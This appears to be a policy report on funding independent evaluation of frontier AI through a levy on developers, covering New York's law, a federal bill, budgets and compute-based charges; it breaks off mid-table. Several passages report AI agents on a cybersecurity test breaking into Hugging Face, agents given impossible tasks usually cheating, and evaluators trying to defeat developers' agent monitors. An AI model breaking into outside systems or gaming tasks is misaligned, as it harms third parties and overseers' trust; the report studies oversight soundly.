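# Setting a levy to pay for independent evaluation of frontier AI models

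## What the levy pays for and how to judge one

A levy for independent evaluation is a compulsory charge on the companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, to pay outside specialists to test them. American laws usually identify these models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to produce them. New York has enacted a charge on frontier model developers that takes effect in January 2027, and a bill in Congress contains another. Both charges would pay for administration, so the testing itself would still depend on other money.

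### What an evaluation involves

New York's AI safety law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, addresses fairly specific dangers. The amending bill, S8828, from the New York State Senate (2026), defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

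An evaluator designs tests for dangers like these. Testers may ask the model specialist questions, have it attack a practice computer network, or use prompts to get past the safeguards that should make it refuse. They also read the developer's records. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes an "independent verification organization" as a licensed body that reviews the evidence, runs or supervises tests, decides whether the system meets stated requirements, and issues findings, favourable or not, with the basis for each.

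Kalkar and colleagues would confine each finding to the version of the system that the evaluator examined and to the uses and conditions on record, so each new version has to be evaluated again. According to a figure they cite, leading laboratories release a model about every two months. Kalkar and colleagues also want checks to continue after release, because a system's behaviour can change with its setting. Evaluation is therefore a recurring cost.

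A levy can pay for staff time and computing, but the developer holds the model, its logs and the surrounding data. Without a legal right of access to them, a fund could have evaluators on contract and little for them to examine. A compliance audit is cheaper and easier to arrange, but the auditor checks whether a company followed its own published safety rules and could finish without ever running the model.

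### Who pays now

Developers pay for a good deal of outside evaluation themselves. Kalkar and colleagues write that external evaluations usually happen because a developer has opted in or commissioned one. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators with employee-like access, and Anthropic then formed a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture to build an evaluation practice. Philanthropy supports nonprofit testers such as METR. Governments run their own institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. New York recently added a centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems, which The Paypers reports is backed by $55 million in donations and capital.

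An evaluator funded by donations or public budgets doesn't need the developer's money but still needs its consent. The developer can refuse, restrict what the testers see, or allow only a few days for testing. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports of limited access to model details and very short deadlines.

When the developer pays, it also chooses the evaluator, and an evaluator who wants the next contract has a reason to be lenient. The usual example is credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to grade the securities they were selling, and a bank that failed to get a top grade from one agency could go to another. Packages of risky mortgages carried the highest rating until the housing market fell. This doesn't prove that AI evaluators have softened their findings, but it is why "independent evaluation" in this report means testing by people whom the developer neither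 employs nor selects. Much of today's paid work does not meet that standard, however honest the testers are.

### The case for a pooled fund

The remedy Kalkar and colleagues propose is a mandatory fund that companies would pay into. A fund administrator, governed separately from the body that licenses evaluators, would choose and pay the evaluator. Neither companies nor evaluators would help govern the administrator, and a publicly accountable body would approve its budget and fees. A company could object to an evaluator over a documented conflict of interest or a gap in qualifications, but could not choose its own.

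The payment rules guard against bias in both directions. Evaluators would receive their money at milestones such as the end of data collection and the delivery of the final assessment, never for a favourable result, and never more for finding more failures. The money itself would sit in five accounts:

- core verification, meaning the contracts for evaluations;
- a protected reserve for replication, retesting and incidents;
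- grants for shared methods and for new evaluators;
- public reporting of aggregate findings;
- administration and oversight.

The argument that developers should pay rests partly on Steven Shavell's 1983 economic analysis of safety regulation. The party that carries on a risky activity knows more about the risk than anyone else but may still spend too little on understanding it. Charging developers puts the cost on those who have the knowledge and earn the profits, instead of on taxpayers.

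The precedents for a levy are weaker than they first appear, because the compulsory fees fund the overseer rather than the audits or trials being overseen. Kalkar and colleagues rely on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which American listed companies fund through compulsory fees, and on the fees that drug makers have paid the US Food and Drug Administration since 1992. The accounting fees pay for oversight of auditors, but each company still hires its own auditor. The drug fees pay for official review of clinical trials, which the drug maker itself arranges.

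A closer match is the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. Its research and review committees work independently of these sponsors. Another is the International Accord, through which clothing brands jointly fund a workplace safety programme with sliding-scale fees, though it covers only brands that choose to sign. A compulsory levy that pays the examiners directly would combine features that these examples mostly have separately, so its designers should not expect to copy an existing statute.

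All four authors are affiliated with the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and organisations in that field could gain from such a fund. They acknowledge that many evaluation methods still lack validation, so a well-financed fund could buy a large amount of weak evidence. The account for shared methods partly addresses this problem. They suggest that fees reflect the expected workload, with bands for families of models, material changes, access needs and complexity, but they give no total budget and no formula for dividing one.

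### Base, rate and the two kinds of levy

The table defines the few terms needed to divide a budget, using invented figures for two developers, A and B. It uses revenue as the base only as an example.

| Term | Meaning | Arithmetic (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | The quantity on which the law charges the levy | A's $8 billion + B's $2 billion = $10 billion |
| Rate | The amount due per unit of the base | A pays $8 billion × 0.5% = $40 million |
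| Fixed-rate levy | The law sets the rate in advance, and proceeds follow the base | 0.5% × $10 billion = $50 million; next year 0.5% × $14 billion = $70 million |
| Cost-recovery levy | The fund sets its budget first and divides it by the expected base | $50 million ÷ $10 billion = 0.5%; next year $50 million ÷ $14 billion = 0.36% |

Under a fixed rate, developers know their rate years ahead, but the fund's income is uncertain. Under cost recovery, the fund can plan its work, but developers have to wait to learn their rate. Cost recovery can still fall short of the budget. If the base in the second year came to $12.6 billion instead of the expected $14 billion, the fund would collect $45 million against a budget of $50 million and would need an operating reserve to cover the gap.

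### What New York has enacted

New York's charge is a cost-recovery levy with one part missing. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to revise it, and signed the revision on 27 March 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The revised act covers developers above certain size thresholds and assigns their oversight to DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), an office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

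Under section 1428(4), the department must charge large frontier developers "in pro rata shares" for the cost of administering the act, including indirect costs. The clause has the same wording in the codified law, as published in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid its share. If a developer pays late, the office can, after notice and a hearing, impose a penalty equal to the assessments owed.

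Pro rata means in proportion, and the act does not specify in proportion to what. The shares could follow revenue, training compute, the number of models, or the number of companies. The choice matters even for a modest bill. The state budget contains $10.4 million for carrying out the act, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report. If the department billed that sum to four hypothetical developers with revenues of $60 billion, $30 billion, $9 billion and $1 billion, equal shares would cost each of them $2.6 million. Shares by revenue would cost the largest $6.24 million and the smallest $104,000.

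The office has power under section 1429 to make rules that could settle the base for the levy, but the published material leaves it undecided. The state's September announcement, as relayed by WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, includes a duty to "pay assessments" but no formula. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide from late November 2026, gives the department's deadlines for registration (1 January 2027) and for summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments (within 30 days of each quarter's end), but says only that assessment payments "require attention".

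The larger limit is that the charge is for administering the act. The act requires developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk. Administering those duties means receiving, checking and publishing documents. The Binghamton centre's help in reviewing safety frameworks for DIGIT is arguably an indirect cost of administration, and so chargeable. It would be much harder to justify charging for the centre's own tests of models, since the act doesn't require developers to undergo them. That may change, as a proposed successor would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

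### What the federal bill would do

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, contains an even narrower charge. Section 4(k) would make large frontier developers register with the Department of Commerce, which would collect fees "sufficient to offset the expenses of administering this subsection" (section 4(k)(4)). The subsection covers the filing of disclosure statements and a published list of those who have filed. The fees would not cover the cost of licensing evaluators, which arises under section 5. The bill was still a proposal in November 2026, when Kalkar and colleagues surveyed the field.

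Under the bill, developers would arrange evaluation through private contracts. Each large developer would hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with its own safety framework, and could pay the auditor directly. The biggest developers would also have to retain a licensed verification organisation, which would report at least every six months on whether their protections were adequate.

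The provisions are clearly meant to limit the conflict of interest. Neither the developer nor its compliance auditor may hold a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the audit's results. A verification organisation would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. It could lose its licence if developers it had assessed failed to control catastrophic risk, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy.

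It is unclear whether such rules make a levy unnecessary. An evaluator that could lose a licence worth years of income has a reason not to be lenient, and a market of private contracts needs no new fund. But the rating agencies of 2008 also held a government designation, and banks still shopped among them. The bill's revocation rule is tougher than designation alone, but it applies only after a failure has come to light, whereas a client can switch evaluators at every renewal. A levy removes that freedom, but it also gives the choice of evaluator to one administrator, whose own independence then matters a great deal.

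### Four tests for a levy

*Federal User Fees: A Design Guide*, which the US Government Accountability Office (the investigative arm of Congress) published in 2008, gives four criteria for judging user fees: revenue adequacy, equity, efficiency and administrative burden. The guide covers fees that people pay for federal services, such as border inspections. The criteria need some adapting for a levy on AI developers, because developers do not request independent evaluation the way importers request clearance.

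A levy's revenue is adequate if it covers the share of evaluation costs its designers intended and keeps covering that share as costs change. Those costs depend on model releases and new dangers, which need not rise and fall with any company's sales. A state levy also carries the risk that a federal statute could displace it and end the proceeds mid-programme. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* notes that New York's law is in tension with the Trump administration's push for a single federal framework.

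Equity is fairness between payers. The guide describes two versions, one in which those who benefit pay and one in which payers contribute according to their means. Kalkar and colleagues add a third, in which those who create the risk pay. These principles can divide the bill differently between a rich developer with one well-understood model and a small developer whose model needs months of testing. Pro rata bills can also rise sharply when there are few payers. In the four-developer illustration above, if the company with 60% of the revenue left New York and the budget stayed the same, the other three would each pay two and a half times as much.

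The guide treats efficiency largely as making users face the cost of what they use. For a levy on developers, the practical issue is how they respond to the charge, including how they try to avoid it. For example, one of the size thresholds in the FRONTIER Act counts "AI-related development expenditures", which are defined to include spending on security and evaluation. The bill does not base any charge on this figure, but a levy that did would charge a developer more for every dollar it spent on making its models safer.

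Administrative burden covers the fund's cost of collecting and enforcing the levy and the payers' cost of complying. With so few payers, collection should be cheap, and most of the expense is likely to come from measuring the base and arguing over it. A levy can save work by using figures that companies already prepare for other legal purposes. The National Law Review's guide advises developers to record their computing assumptions and their affiliates' revenue before the New York deadline, so some of the paperwork for a levy based on computing or revenue already exists. Nobody has tested whether those figures would pass an audit once money depended on them.

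## Work out what a year of evaluation costs

A levy designer needs a budget before choosing a base, because the budget determines how high the rate on any base must be. Published prices for evaluations are scarce, but evaluators and governments have disclosed a few bills and many budgets. These support a rough estimate if the designer keeps track of what each figure includes.

The formula is short:

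**Budget = fixed costs + sum over evaluation types of (number × unit cost) + reserve**

The fund pays its fixed costs even in a year when no developer releases a model. These are permanent staff, secure offices and computers, and test development. The unit cost is the cost of one more evaluation. Most of it goes on outside experts, trials with human participants, retests and tokens. Tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and developers charge for a model's use by the token. The reserve pays for unscheduled work.

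A fund that hires outside evaluators, as Kalkar and colleagues propose, still has to pay for their permanent staff. It can pay a yearly retainer, which counts as a fixed cost, or let evaluators include a share of those salaries in the price of each evaluation. Counting the same salaries both ways would make the levy too high.

### Staff, security and new tests

Salaries are likely to be the largest fixed cost, because evaluators recruit from the same small pool of people as the developers. METR's Elizabeth Barnes writes that the nonprofit competes with AI companies for staff, and that its hiring is partly limited by how much money it can raise as pay at those companies rises sharply. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, and according to a column in Mint many of them took a pay cut to join. A new fund can't count on enough people accepting lower pay.

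Evaluators also need to protect confidential material and monitor their own computing. METR (2026) disclosed that an attacker had stolen one of its access keys and used about $600,000 worth of publicly available models over three weeks, on credits a developer had given METR for free. METR missed the theft partly because heavy use and strange error messages are normal in its work. It must use a lot of tokens itself to have overlooked that much extra use, and a fund should pay for proper metering from the start.

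Tests also need replacing as models improve. METR measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. It expanded its set of tasks in January 2026, but METR (2026) reported in February that the new set was nearly saturated, meaning that the best models passed so many of the tasks that the results barely distinguished them. The remedy was to design longer tasks. A budget that treats test development as a one-off start-up cost will therefore run short within a year or two.

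### What a single evaluation costs

One of the few itemised figures comes from the investigation of a July 2026 incident, in which agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let in three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days at OpenAI's premises, a collection of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents at work. The investigators used roughly $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models.

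OpenAI supplied those credits free, and METR took no payment for the inquiry, which is its standard policy. The $400,000 is METR's estimate of the credits it spent, so it probably overstates what the computing cost OpenAI. It also leaves out the investigators' salaries and the time OpenAI's staff spent gathering data. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, adds that the investigators used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

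The tokens almost certainly cost more than the investigators' time. At an invented but plausible rate of $10,000 a week each, the three investigators would have cost $120,000 if they had all worked full time for the four weeks between their first visit and publication. That is less than a third of the token bill. The transcripts were so long that the investigators handed much of the reading to AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable". Further checking would have added to the labour cost if people did it, or to the token bill if models did.

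The inquiry also outgrew the two days OpenAI first planned for it on its premises. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, once to clear up questions about the data and once to supply fuller transcripts. The inquiry still excluded earlier incidents during training and OpenAI's plans for fixing the problem. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a thorough inquiry needs, among other things, interviews with staff, the ability to run every model involved and searches through the training data. Ideally it would include ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and repeat some of the training to see how the model's behaviour changes. Because of that retraining, a full inquiry could cost many times $400,000.

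Other evaluations are mostly labour. In March 2026 one METR employee finished a three-week attempt to defeat the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. In October a METR employee and a Redwood employee reported on three weeks of the same work at OpenAI. At an invented rate of $10,000 per person per week, the staff time costs $30,000 for the first evaluation and $60,000 for the second.

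Human comparison trials also require paying participants. To find out whether a model helps a novice with a dangerous task, an evaluator gives the model to one group, gives another group only ordinary tools such as a search engine, and compares the results. For example, a trial with 100 participants who each work 40 hours at $100 an hour would cost $400,000 in wages, before any laboratory space or supervision. A model that refuses to help doesn't make the trial cheaper, because participants still have to try.

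The evaluator may have to repeat part of the work after the developer repairs a weakness or changes the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping findings current by combining occasional deep reviews, continuous automated monitoring, and extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident. For the fund, monitoring is mainly a fixed cost, deep reviews have a unit cost, and incident reviews are paid for from the reserve.

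Brundage and colleagues also sort audits into four levels of assurance. They recommend the first, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI, and the second as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. The second level requires more confidential information, less reliance on the company's own statements and a wider look at the company. This takes more expert time, so a law that raises the required level from the first to the second should also raise the unit cost in the budget.

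### Why longer tasks cost more to test

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., November 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls quickly, but that running benchmarks on the newest models has become more expensive. A fund has to test the newest models, so it faces the rising price even as token prices fall.

Part of the reason is that at each step an agent typically rereads the record of everything it has done so far. If every step adds *k* tokens to the record, the model reads a total of *k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens over *n* steps. With 2,000 tokens per step, a task of 100 steps takes about 10 million tokens and a task of 200 steps takes about 40 million, four times as many. The cost rises less steeply than this because developers usually charge less for text that the model has read before, and agents can summarise old steps. It is still likely to rise faster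 than the length of the task.

The cost of measuring human performance rises with the length of the task, because the evaluator has to pay skilled people to do the task to find out how long it takes them. If an evaluator has 50 tasks and pays three people $150 an hour to attempt each one, this would cost $22,500 for one-hour tasks and $360,000 for sixteen-hour tasks. The evaluator must also pay someone to write each task and check that it has a solution. METR found that many of the agents in the Hugging Face incident had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and that these agents usually looked for a way to cheat.

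### How many evaluations a year

Kalkar and colleagues cite a rate of one release about every two months for each leading developer, or about six a year. Anthropic matched that rate in 2025, releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, the first Claude 4 models in May, Opus 4.1 in August, Sonnet 4.5 in September, Haiku 4.5 in October and Opus 4.5 in November. OpenAI had five releases that year (GPT-4.5, o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2), or at least ten if smaller, open-weight and coding versions count.

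Developers kept releasing models in 2026, but much of the outside work that year was not prompted by a release. METR lists eight reviews or evaluations of a particular company's models or safeguards between January and 5 November. Only two evaluated a new model before its release, GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. The other six examined a developer's risk report or tried to break its monitoring systems. Six of the eight concerned Anthropic and two concerned OpenAI, which reflects who invited METR more than where the risks lie.

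That list omits the Hugging Face inquiry and a study described in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. A budget based only on public releases would have covered neither, and a fee per release would not have recovered their cost.

The cost depends on how quickly evaluations must be finished as well as how many there are. METR published its reviews of Anthropic's February and August reports on the risks of automated research more than two months after each report. That delay may be acceptable for a periodic report, but a developer won't want to hold up a model's release that long. To finish sooner, an evaluator needs spare staff, and the fund has to pay for them in quiet months as well.

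Statutes can set a minimum amount of evaluation per year. Kalkar and colleagues report that Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. The FRONTIER bill would require reports every six months, which means at least ten a year for five developers, even if none of them released a model.

The US government's testing centre gives a rough idea of what a small budget can achieve. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. If the centre had spent two full years of a $10 million annual budget on nothing else, the average would be at most $500,000 an evaluation. The cost to the public could be higher, because evaluators from other agencies may take part. The total also doesn't show how many of the evaluations were thorough.

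### What evaluators spend today

The UK AI Security Institute says its funding is £66 million per financial year. As a price for evaluation alone, that is too high because it also pays for research and policy advice, but too low because the institute has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of computing in national facilities. The Mint column adds that the government gave the institute £240 million in 2025, which would last between three and four years at the current rate. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million in October 2026. A designer would need to know how many years that sum covers before adding any of it to the £66 million.

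The American counterpart, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has a far smaller budget. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, gave the same figure in a letter asking Congress to fund the centre's parent agency fully. Federal Budget IQ quotes the congressional agreement as providing "up to $10,000,000", which makes the figure a ceiling. The parent agency's slides, *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), show $11 million and a request to raise it to $28 million in fiscal year 2027. Congress had not settled that request when Gates and Szakal presented the slides in June.

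METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. The increase shows how quickly donors' interest has grown, but commitments are a poor guide to yearly spending because donors often pay them over several years. In 2024, for example, METR announced about $17 million as its part of a $38 million joint grant (*New Support Through The Audacious Project*). METR accepts no money from AI companies but uses "significant free tokens" from them, so its cash budget understates the cost of its work by an amount that only those companies could calculate.

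Research groups that run benchmarks face the same expense on a smaller scale. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a grant of $600,000 in July 2026 for a compute budget alone. On a much larger scale, Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab will develop ways to detect biological threats, not evaluate developers, but its funding suggests that a budget focused on salaries could seriously underestimate the cost of using models.

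### An illustrative budget of $120 million

The budget below uses invented figures, chosen to be consistent with the evidence above. It assumes five developers, each undergoing four major evaluations a year for new models and eight minor ones for updated versions, risk reports and monitoring systems.

| Item (illustration) | Number | Unit cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs | | | $60 million |
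| Major evaluations | 20 | $2 million | $40 million |
| Minor evaluations | 40 | $250,000 | $10 million |
| Reserve | | | $10 million |
| **Budget** | | | **$120 million** |

The fixed costs would be $44 million for 110 permanent staff at $400,000 each, including benefits and overheads, $8 million for secure premises and equipment, and $8 million for contracts for new tests. The British institute has about as many technical staff. If the British budget is about eight times the American budget of $10 million, the total of $120 million is about one and a half times what Britain spends.

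Each major evaluation would cost $2 million, made up of $700,000 for tokens, $700,000 for 70 weeks of outside specialists' time, $400,000 for the human trial described earlier and $200,000 for retests. Each minor one would cost $250,000, made up of $100,000 for tokens, $120,000 for 12 weeks of specialists' time and $30,000 for follow-up. The token budget for a major evaluation is less than twice what METR used on a single incident.

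The reserve would pay for five extra major evaluations or a 20% overrun on all the scheduled ones. It could also cover nearly twenty inquiries on the scale of METR's, counting the tokens and the staff time estimated above. Britain evidently expects such work to need more money, since Professional Security's *Budget comments* reports £40 million for a new unit to investigate and respond to incidents with rogue agents. If the fund doesn't spend the reserve in the first year, it won't need to collect it again in the second. The budget would then fall to $110 million, and the yearly reset of the rate would have to reflect that.

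### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others alone.

| Assumption (illustration) | Low to high | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs | $48 million to $72 million | $108 million to $132 million |
| Number of major evaluations | 10 to 40 | $100 million to $160 million |
| Unit cost of a major evaluation | $1 million to $4 million | $100 million to $160 million |
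| Number of minor evaluations | 20 to 80 | $115 million to $130 million |
| Unit cost of a minor evaluation | $125,000 to $500,000 | $115 million to $130 million |
| Reserve | $5 million to $20 million | $115 million to $130 million |

This table varies fixed costs by a fifth and halves or doubles everything else. Those ranges are a judgement, and they determine which cost moves the total most. A 10% rise in fixed costs would add $6 million, while a 10% rise in major evaluations would add $4 million. Fixed costs have a narrower range because the fund decides how many permanent staff to hire and knows most of their salaries when it sets the budget. It doesn't control how often developers release models, how long the tests have to be, or what a token costs. The main risk is that a bidding war for staff could push fixed costs well past $72 million, the top of the range.

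Increases in the number and unit cost of major evaluations also compound. If both doubled, major evaluations would cost $160 million and the whole budget would reach $240 million. That could happen without any mistake by the fund if developers released models twice as often and the new models needed much longer tests.

The budget therefore depends heavily on the definition of "major". Reclassifying ten updates from minor to major would add $17.5 million. Evaluators would gain work from a broad definition and developers would save money with a narrow one, so the fund should write the test for a major evaluation into its rules before the year begins. The test could be a measured jump in capability or the removal of an important safeguard. The name of a release is a poor guide because developers can choose version numbers to suit themselves.

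The other large decision is who supplies the tokens, which account for $18 million of the budget at the figures above. If the fund bought them at list price, it would return that part of the levy to the companies that paid it, and each developer would set the price of its own evaluation. If the law instead required developers to supply model use free, the budget would fall to $102 million. The duty to supply tokens would need to cover speed as well as quantity, since METR could analyse the Hugging Face transcripts quickly only because OpenAI gave it unusually high rate limits.

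## Consider a charge on training compute

The designer of a levy will probably consider training compute first, because the laws on frontier models already use it. Compute is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the largest training runs take more than 10^26 FLOP. A compute levy would charge a developer a fixed amount for each 10^26 FLOP it used to train its models.

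### Why the base appeals to legislators

A developer has to reserve chips before it starts training, so it can estimate the total compute before the model exists. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to make that estimate before the main training run. If the total will pass the EU's threshold, they must notify the Commission within two weeks. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's research centre, estimates that a developer is typically certain it will pass the threshold only one to three weeks before the run begins, and that the run usually lasts two to four months. A fund could therefore book evaluators while a model was still in training, but it couldn't predict how much compute the levy would cover over a whole budget year.

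Existing laws also define compute thresholds that a levy could reuse. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. New York's RAISE Act and California's 2025 law on frontier AI set the threshold at 10^26. In the EU, a developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and if the Commission agrees, the model leaves the category. A levy based on that category would then no longer apply to the model.

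The EU threshold may also change. France and Germany want a higher one (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*), and the Commission can change it without new legislation. Erben and colleagues recommend 10^26. By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

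The third attraction is that compute has loosely tracked capability. Erben and colleagues cite data on 231 language models in which those with more training compute were better at predicting the next word. The relationship is stronger for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data, than for later stages. Compute also predicts average scores across many tasks much better than scores on any single task, such as helping with a cyberattack.

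Training compute is a poor guide to the cost of testing a model. A model trained with ten times the compute doesn't need ten times as many specialists to test it. A compute charge is therefore easier to defend as a way to charge developers according to their ability to pay, since large training runs are expensive, than as a way to charge them for the testing their models need.

### Two ways to count the operations

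Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes the two methods in common use. One starts from the hardware:

**Training compute = number of chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation**

Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for the most operations a chip can do in a second. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chips reach in practice. They fall short because they spend time waiting for data, or for other calculations to finish. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips for 100 days, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, which is about that of Nvidia's H100. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days. At a utilisation of 0.35 the total is:

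100,000 × 8,640,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP

Utilisation is the least certain of the four numbers. Epoch AI puts it at around 30% to 50% for large runs, and Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60%. Within Epoch AI's range, the same chips running for the same 100 days could have performed between 2.6 × 10^26 and 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

The second method ignores the chips and counts the operations that the model's design requires:

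**Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. For each training token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Training a hypothetical model with 2 trillion parameters on 25 trillion tokens would need 6 × 2 trillion × 25 trillion = 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the same as the run above. The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter for every token. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters at a time, the count should include only the active ones.

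In practice the two methods seldom agree so closely. Erben and colleagues compared them on 23 estimates and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They propose that developers report both figures and that the regulator use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. If the methods gave 3 × 10^26 and 4.2 × 10^26, the mean would be about 3.5 × 10^26.

A 40% difference in the FLOP count rarely affects whether a model crosses a threshold, because most models fall well above or well below it. Under a charge per FLOP, the same difference changes the bill by 40%.

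### What the European guidelines require

The guidelines are the most detailed official rules for counting training compute that a levy designer could borrow. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. An amendment in July 2026 postponed other parts of the act but left these developers' duties in place, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*.

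The general rule is that a developer should count all computing that contributed to the model's capabilities. The table gives the main cases.

| The developer counts | The developer may leave out |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and later training that changes the model's parameters | Evaluations and attempts to break the model's safeguards |
| Generating training data that isn't public, including samples it threw away | Generating training data that anyone can obtain |
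| Training other models whose parameters it merged into this one | Exploratory research and failed experiments |
| | Training a larger model from which this one learned, or a model used only to score its answers |

Leaving out evaluations helps a levy, because a developer's bill wouldn't rise when it did more safety testing, as it would under the FRONTIER Act's measure of spending. Leaving out the larger model is a much bigger concession, because a developer could use most of its computing on that model.

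A developer may choose its own method of estimating training compute, as long as, in its best judgement, the reported estimate is accurate to within 30%. It must keep a record of the method, the assumptions and the uncertainties. When it notifies the Commission, it must give the total to two significant figures and describe any approximations.

The 30% margin would let developers underpay a levy. A developer whose true total was 3 × 10^26 could report 2.3 × 10^26, since 2.3 plus 30% is about 3, and cut its bill by 23%. Erben and colleagues suggest a further concession for thresholds, under which developers need not track minor operations in detail if together they make up less than 20% of the total. Both rules save paperwork where a regulator only needs to know whether a model is above a threshold. A levy would need a narrower margin, or a provisional bill based on the estimate and a corrected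 one after training ends.

### Three ways to set the rate

The simplest schedule charges one price per 10^26 FLOP. Another charges only for compute above a threshold, so smaller developers pay nothing. A third uses rising bands, with a higher price for each additional 10^26 FLOP once a developer's total passes a certain level. The next table divides the $120 million budget from the previous section among five invented developers.

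| Developer (illustration) | Training compute in the year | One price | Excess over 10^26 | Rising bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 × 10^26 | $48.0 million | $52.8 million | $60.0 million |
| B | 9 × 10^26 | $36.0 million | $38.4 million | $40.0 million |
| C | 5 × 10^26 | $20.0 million | $19.2 million | $13.3 million |
| D | 3 × 10^26 | $12.0 million | $9.6 million | $6.7 million |
| E | 1 × 10^26 | $4.0 million | $0 | $0 |

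The single price is $4 million per 10^26 FLOP, and the price on the excess is $4.8 million. In the banded schedule, the first 10^26 FLOP is free, the next four units of 10^26 cost $3.33 million each, and each unit above that costs $6.67 million.

Charging only for compute above the threshold avoids a sudden jump in the levy that might lead developers to keep training runs just under the threshold. A developer that trained with 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP would owe $48,000, compared with about $4 million if the levy applied to all of its compute.

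The free allowance and the bands should apply to a developer's total for the year. If they applied to each model, developer A could cut its banded bill from $60 million to $30 million at the same rates by replacing its one run of 12 × 10^26 with three runs of 4 × 10^26. Three smaller models aren't a perfect substitute for one large one, but a saving of that size would matter to a developer that had planned several models anyway.

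All three schedules would go out of date quickly. Erben and colleagues report that training compute for notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. If all five developers' compute grew fourfold, a fixed price of $4 million would raise $480 million the next year, though the budget would have no reason to quadruple. Under the bands, D would go from 3 × 10^26 to 12 × 10^26 and pay $60 million, the same as A paid the year before. The law would have to adjust the band edges as well as the price, or define the bands relative to the year's largest run.

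Individual training runs are also large enough to make the levy's income erratic. In the 2023 data used in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), Google's Gemini Ultra accounted for about 37% of the training compute for all models released that year. If a developer of that size trained nothing the following year, a fixed-rate levy would lose more than a third of its income, while a cost-recovery levy would raise every other developer's bill by almost 60%.

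### How many developers would pay

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would exceed each threshold. They projected the world's total AI computing, assumed that 40% of it (30% from 2027) would go to training models for release, and divided that share among models of different sizes as developers had done from 2017 to 2023.

| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2028 (median) | 90% interval |
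|---|---|---|---|
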